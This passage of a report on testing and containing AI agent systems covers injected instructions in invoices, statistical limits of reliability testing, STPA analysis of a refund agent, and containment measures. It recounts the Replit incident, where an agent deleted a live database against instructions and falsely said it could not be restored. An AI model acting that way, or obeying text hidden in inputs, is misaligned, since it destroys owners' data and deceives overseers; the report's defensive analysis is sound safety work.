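| Shutting down automatically | Stops an error from spreading | Lets the attacker stop the business with a false alarm |
| Showing the checker the original invoice | Lets it catch copying mistakes | Exposes it to text hidden in the invoice |

The last row shows a weakness in the earlier suggestion to send the second payment agent the invoice along with the summary. If the invoice contains malicious instructions, both agents read them, and if they run on the same model, both may obey. Henderson and Nagpal's advice to have a second agent verify critical actions has the same weakness. The company can still benefit from the second agent's review by adding a check that hidden text cannot influence, such as an ordinary program that compares the account number with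 the one on file.

Automatic shutdown needs a similar compromise. A rule that stops all payments after one suspicious invoice would let anyone who can send an invoice halt the company's payments. If the rule holds only the suspicious payment for a person to review, a false alarm does much less harm. An attacker could still overwhelm the reviewers with thousands of suspicious invoices, so the company would also need to limit how many it accepts from one sender.

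Attacks make it harder to reconcile the need to update quickly with the need to test first. When someone discovers an injection that works, the company wants to change the model or its instructions within hours, before attackers can reuse it. But any change can alter how the agents handle ordinary invoices, and it makes earlier measurements of their reliability out of date. The company can switch off the affected tool while it tests the update, if people can do the tool's work in the meantime.

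## What assurance can be given for a system of agents

The lower the failure rate the company wants to rule out, the longer it should test an update before switching its agents back on. If an agent fails on a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

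| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the last row to about 47,400. The agent must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average would complete 30,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time. For a company that pays 200 invoices a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a wrong payment every 50 days on average.

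Ordinary tests of agents are far smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests running each task 10 to 50 times and, for safety-critical tasks, requiring success on every run. An agent that fails on 2% of runs would still succeed on all ten runs of the smallest such test 82% of the time. To avoid reading too much into small tests, *AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the range of plausible success rates includes the required rate. With 50 runs and a required rate of 90%, its formula gives a pass only for 50 successes, a fail for 40 or fewer, and "inconclusive" for 41 to 49.

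A clean result can also fail to distinguish a safer system from a more dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 with one that does so half as often. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the first would give no harmful responses 59% of the time and the second 77%, so a clean result is only slight evidence for the safer model. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would be strong evidence. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, adds that besides the test being large enough, its inputs must resemble those in real use, and passing must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test.

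The runs must be independent too. If the company replays 100 old invoices 300 times each, and failures depend mainly on the invoice, its 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs would. Published results often leave it unclear whether runs were independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One came from repeated runs of a single task, and another was a count of tasks, each of which the model had attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A 0% reported without the total number of trials could also be a small rate rounded down.

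### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced the problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

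Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating from the improvement. For the first program, they estimated from the trend that removing 23 bugs would be enough, but that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In the paper's example, a military control system, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The paper also shows that, for an observer with no other information, a program that has run for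 t hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another t hours without one.

Payment agents have an easier reliability target than aircraft. They also handle few inputs, so the company can run tests in parallel and get through them faster than real inputs arrive. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for systems that receive inputs this slowly. At a hypothetical 10 cents a run, 30,000 test runs would cost 3,000 euros.

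Judging the results may cost more. A person who spent a minute on each run would need 500 hours. The company could use another language model as the judge, but if the judge missed half of all failures, a test with no reported failures would support a claim only half as strong, or 1 in 5,000. If the judge read the bare dollar sign the same way as the agent, it would miss every failure of that kind. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about conventional software. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging answers. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, which depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

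### What old evidence is worth after a change

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a reliability figure describes a program in one environment, and that engineers had no method for converting it to a figure for another environment. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long run without failures. A new model version is a much bigger change than a repair, and the company cannot inspect it the way it could inspect an edited row in a table.

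A provider's good record provides only a little assurance. Under the simplest assumptions in the 1993 paper, if all n earlier products succeeded, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight harmless updates, the ninth therefore has a 90% chance of being harmless, assuming the updates are alike.

Old logs can settle part of the question. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study agents whose actions pass through a gate, a piece of software that can block an action if a second model rates it as too risky. Before making the gate stricter, a company can replay its logs under the new rule, and each recorded run falls into one of three groups:

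1. The new gate would have allowed every action. The recorded outcome still holds.
2. The new gate would have ended the run. The log contains everything up to that point, and the company must decide how to value an unfinished task.
3. The new gate would have refused an action and let the agent try something else. The log contains nothing about what the agent would have done next, so the company must restore a saved copy of the system at that point and run it again.

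In a test environment where agents ran commands, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either of two gates of the third kind was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked cases from saved states gave the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. When the log showed whether harm had occurred but not at which step, the upper limit on harm rose by as much as two and a half times, because nobody could tell whether the gate would have acted in time.

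Companies can apply the same method to a new model by giving it the inputs the old one received. But the recorded outcome holds only if the new model takes the same actions throughout, and even two runs of the same model often diverge early. The method also assumes that nothing else has changed and that nobody has told the agent about the new gate.

### One run of a group

When agents interact, each test run has to include all of them. Suppose the company tests ten agents separately and shows that each fails less than once in 10,000 runs. Adding the ten limits gives up to 1 failure in 1,000 runs for the group, but this total covers only failures that appear when an agent is tested alone. The two transfer programs that moved the same 10,000 euros back and forth would both have passed separate tests.

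Reid and colleagues recommend simulating the whole group of agents in the configuration that the company will deploy, over many rounds of interaction. They advise starting the simulation with few agents and few permitted actions, and concede that methods for such tests are immature.

Testing may also take too long. The agents that attacked Hugging Face developed their conventions over days. If one run lasts a day and the company can run 100 copies of the whole group at once, 30,000 runs take 300 days, by which time the provider has probably replaced the model. The company must also clear shared memory and files between runs, because a false claim left from one run can affect the next, and the runs are then no longer independent.

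### STPA on an agent that issues refunds

Tests cannot cover every situation, so engineers also search a design for dangerous ones. In Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be harmful in some circumstances, even when every component works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's stages, and the hypothetical case below applies them.

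An online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders and tell a payment service to issue refunds. A warehouse program records returned parcels. Each day the agent writes a report for a supervisor, who can change its instructions or suspend it.

A **loss** is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. Here, the shop could pay out money it does not owe, or a customer might not receive money the shop owes them.

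**Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, the refunds on an order could add up to more than the shop owes. Reversing this hazard gives a constraint that the design must enforce, which is that refunds on an order never exceed what the shop owes.

The analyst draws the **control structure**, which shows who can give commands to whom and how each finds out what happened. The supervisor commands the agent and learns the results from the agent's report. The agent commands the payment service and learns the results from the service's confirmations and the warehouse records.

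**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks how it could be dangerous in four ways.

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The parcel has arrived, but the agent issues no refund |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The agent refunds an order that it has already refunded |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent issues the refund before the warehouse has opened the parcel |
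| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The supervisor ends a suspension before anyone has fixed the fault |

**Scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. There are at least three ways for the agent to refund an order twice:

- The payment service makes the refund, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent assumes that the refund failed and orders it again.
- Two copies of the agent handle an email and a chat from the same customer. Both check the order before either has issued the refund.
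- The customer writes that a supervisor has approved a second refund, and the agent believes it.

In the first scenario, only a connection fails. The agent retries the failed request, which is usually sensible, and the service carries out two valid orders. The supervisor may not find out, because the agent's report lists one refund.

Giving each refund a unique number that the service will accept only once prevents the first scenario, but not the other two if the agent creates a new number each time. A better repair is for the payment service to compare the total refunded with the price paid, whatever the agent requests. The service still needs the warehouse records to check whether the shop owes anything at all. The supervisor's report should come from the payment service's records. All these repairs are in ordinary software, and the analyst can find them without knowing how often the model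 makes mistakes.

STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on the analyst's imagination. Agents make failures harder to imagine because they can use a tool in ways its designers did not consider. A diagram of OpenAI's sandboxes would have included the shared service for installing software, but the analyst would still have had to ask whether agents could leave messages there.

### Whether the method transfers to AI

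Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company does its own research with a model it does not fully trust. The analysis identified possible causes of harm that less structured methods might miss, and Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to existing tests of models. However, one researcher did the analysis on paper, and no second team applied another method for comparison. The best practical evidence Mylius cites comes from conventional software, where two Google engineers used STPA part-time for five months and found defects. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this estimate was made in hindsight.

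Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer a list of AI-related prompts to help analysts find scenarios. They work through a simple control loop and say they have not yet fully addressed systems with several agents, the case that matters most for emergent failures. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The tool's controllers include the model, the output validation software and the on-call engineer. One hazard it found is a report being emailed while validation errors remain unresolved, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

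Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue more broadly that AI is not so new that it requires reinventing safety. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Like Leveson, they hold that good components do not guarantee a safe system, and they treat a model's test scores as evidence only about a component. They give the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The new version had important differences that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. A company makes a similar inference when it relies on test results for an agent that was run in another company's harness.

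Kroll and colleagues also argue that people usually knew of the danger before a disaster, but that business pressure, rushed work or poor communication kept anyone from acting. The warnings that OpenAI's staff missed before the attack on Hugging Face fit this account. But Kroll and colleagues argue from past disasters and do not test whether AI companies that adopt these methods have fewer accidents. The case for STPA is strongest for the permissions, confirmations and reports around a model, which resemble the systems that engineers developed it for, and much weaker for what the model will write.

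### Breaking parts on purpose

Engineers can test many of the scenarios STPA produces by causing the fault themselves. This is called fault injection, or chaos testing when done across a whole running system. Reid and colleagues suggest making an agent unavailable, delaying responses, corrupting a message between agents and making two tools return contradictory results. The tester then observes whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

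Fault injection makes rare conditions common enough to test. Suppose the payment service loses one confirmation in 10,000, and the agent then issues a second refund 10% of the time. A double refund would occur about once in 100,000 runs, and an ordinary test of 30,000 runs would miss it about three times in four. If the tester removes the confirmation on every run, 50 runs have a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem.

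Testing with missing confirmations can also support stronger claims. After a repair, 300 such runs without a double refund put the agent's rate of double refunds in this situation below 1%. If one confirmation in 10,000 gets lost, the rate of double refunds from this cause is below one in a million across ordinary runs. Showing that directly would take three million ordinary runs. The calculation covers only double refunds caused by lost confirmations, and it holds only if the shop knows how often confirmations get lost.

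Testers can inject only the faults they think of. Faults can also combine, and 20 kinds of fault make 190 pairs. Language models make testing harder because a corrupted message can take countless forms. For example, agents that reject a false claim when it is stated plainly may accept it when it is presented as company policy.

The people who approve an agent's actions are also part of the system. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the actions that staff must approve and counting how many they catch. Hsu and colleagues' draft would use such evidence to classify the agent as working without step-by-step approval if records show that staff approve everything by reflex, even if the software still asks for their approval.

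### Containing a failure

Containment limits the damage from failures that testing and analysis have missed. Each measure interrupts a particular mechanism.

| Measure | Mechanism it interrupts | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker: after several failed calls, the harness blocks a tool for a while, then tries it once | Overload from repeated retries | A wrong refund, which counts as a successful call |
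| Rate limit: the agent may issue only so many refunds an hour | Rapid repetition of one mistake | One very harmful action |
| Separated permissions: each agent can reach only what its job requires | Spread of damage from one agent's job to other systems | Misuse of a permission the agent needs |
| Reversible actions: people can cancel or undo what the agent did | The step from a wrong action to a lasting loss | Harm that nobody notices in time, or data that has already leaked |

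A circuit breaker helps against metastable failures, in which retries keep a service overloaded, but it must also cover any agents that the stopped agent has started. Reid and colleagues warn that these agents can keep running after someone stops the agent supervising them. They recommend passing the shutdown on to these agents and giving every agent a time limit.

Rate limits make the worst-case loss easy to calculate. If the agent can refund at most 200 euros at a time and 20 times an hour, it can lose no more than 4,000 euros an hour. If a fault starts on Friday at 6 p.m. and nobody looks until Monday at 8 a.m., it can lose 248,000 euros. Adding a total limit of 10,000 euros that only a person can reset would cap the loss, but it would also delay refunds on a busy weekend.

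Separating agents' permissions fails if one agent can ask another to act for it. An agent without permission to issue refunds may send a request to the refund agent, which assumes somebody has authorised the request. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorisation at every sensitive action and passing on only the permissions the task needs.

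Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily people can reverse them. Drafting an email is fully reversible, placing a hold on a card is partly reversible, and sending money is irreversible. By this measure, an assistant that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval is riskier than an agent that works alone but can only read. Reading can also be risky when the agent has access to sensitive data.

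Checks and backups also cost money. Xing and Lin propose adjusting them to the risk, with more redundancy for critical tasks and less for routine ones. That saves money only if the system can identify which tasks are critical.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building with it. Lemkin described the incident on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there. Their accounts agree on the main facts, but they are not an engineering report.

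According to Lemkin, the agent had instructions to make no further changes. After the deletion, it told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Masad acknowledged that an agent working in the development environment, used for trying things out, had deleted data from the live production system. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases. Zhao and colleagues cite Replit as an example of a provider that added this protection only after the damage.

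Separated permissions would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent decided to do. The instruction to change nothing did not prevent it, because it worked only if the model followed it. Separating permissions would not help with an agent whose job is to change the live database.

A circuit breaker or a rate limit probably would not have helped, because deleting a database can take a single command, which the database executes without error. Either measure would need a rule about the command itself, such as requiring a person's approval for any deletion in production.

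The loss was limited because the damage could be reversed, but the agent nearly prevented the recovery by falsely reporting that it was impossible. In STPA's terms, Lemkin controlled the recovery and received wrong feedback. The shop's supervisor is open to the same problem if the agent writes the only report on refunds. People need a way to check and restore the system without relying on the agent.

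One incident cannot show which measure works best in general. Reid and colleagues point out that the public mostly hears about dramatic failures, while companies keep quieter ones private. A wrong refund that nobody notices would be a much harder test of rate limits and reports than a missing database.

### One owner, several owners, or no common authority

Lemkin and Replit could repair their system because together they controlled all of it. Reid and colleagues' framework, which the Gradient Institute published for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts systems of agents by how much common authority their owners have.

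| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | The refund agent's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | It works with the shop's own warehouse agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | The agreement, or a platform that enforces it | It deals with sellers' agents on a marketplace |
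| Open environment | No central authority | Verification, or no trust at all | It deals with any agent a customer happens to use |

In the first tier, the shop can test the whole group, read every log and stop every agent. In the second, it can see only its own side. Agents may use the same form and still misunderstand each other, for example if one company uses "deadline" to mean the day a parcel leaves and another uses it to mean the day it arrives. Actions are also harder to reverse, because the shop needs the other organisation's cooperation to take back money or data. Shared message formats, identity systems and rules for disputes can help, but the shop cannot introduce them alone. In the third tier, it has to treat every unknown agent as untrusted and check what it can.

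A company can be in a higher tier than it thinks. The shop may have built its refund agent for human customers, but if a customer sends an agent to claim the refund, the system includes an agent that the shop does not govern. Tests with human messages would not cover how the two agents affect each other.

The framework helps organise decisions but does not prescribe controls or measure how well they work. For assurance, it is most useful as a prompt to identify who has the power to apply each control. A safety argument that relies on stopping another company's agent has a gap, however well the shop tests its own.

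### Current guidance

Governments and standards bodies have published a good deal of advice on agents. Besides the Five Eyes agencies' guidance and OWASP's list, Reid and colleagues recommend the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in 2026. Hsu and colleagues describe SAFR, a framework from Singapore's central bank, as more prescriptive than their own about the controls that must operate while an agent runs. They also cite AI 800-4, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems, such as noticing gradual changes in behaviour and collecting logs from many places.

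American banks have less guidance. In April 2026, federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, new guidance on managing model risk, but excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope. Hsu, who once led one of those agencies, and colleagues say that no published standard specifies how to state what an agent may do, and under what containment, in a form that others can test. They have their own proposal for filling this gap, so they have some interest in concluding that it exists.

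Older industries have not fully solved this problem either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that engineers using IEC 61508, a common standard for safety-critical systems, still could not agree on how reliable a system was when its makers had followed the recommended practices. A company that follows all the advice on agents will probably have a safer system, but it will not know from that alone how often the system will fail.

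### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the claim must be explicit because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

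Hsu and colleagues' draft gives a suitable form for an assurance claim about an agent. The claim states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. It also records whether the agent has been tested by the company itself, by an independent assessor or not at all. A high average score does not make up for failing an essential safety requirement. For a system of several agents, the record must include who can send messages or delegate work to whom, and a new route for delegation normally voids the claim.

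With today's methods, the shop could make claims like these for its refund agent.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price paid, or 10,000 euros before a person resets the limit | Inspection of the payment service's code, and attempts to break the limits | Wrong refunds within the limits |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests lead to a wrong refund | 30,000 clean runs of the whole system on a random sample of real requests, with reliable judging | Attackers, new kinds of request and later versions of the model |
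| A lost confirmation does not cause a second refund | Fault injection | Combinations of faults that nobody tried |
| Staff can stop every agent and correct the accounts within a day | Regular drills, using records that the agents cannot change | Money that customers have already withdrawn |

The first claim is the strongest, because it depends on ordinary software and can still hold after the model changes. The second is the most expensive to support and the first to go out of date. If the provider updates the model every two months, the shop must repeat the test six times a year or accept a weaker claim. Under the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

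Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that a good development process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. A safety case for the refund agent should therefore rest mainly on how much money the agent can lose, with the measured failure rate used to decide whether the agent is worth running.

The shop could not honestly claim that its agents will never fail through an unforeseen interaction. It also has no basis for giving a failure rate under attack, since an attacker does not choose requests at random. The shop can make claims about the agents that customers bring only in terms of what its own software will let them do.
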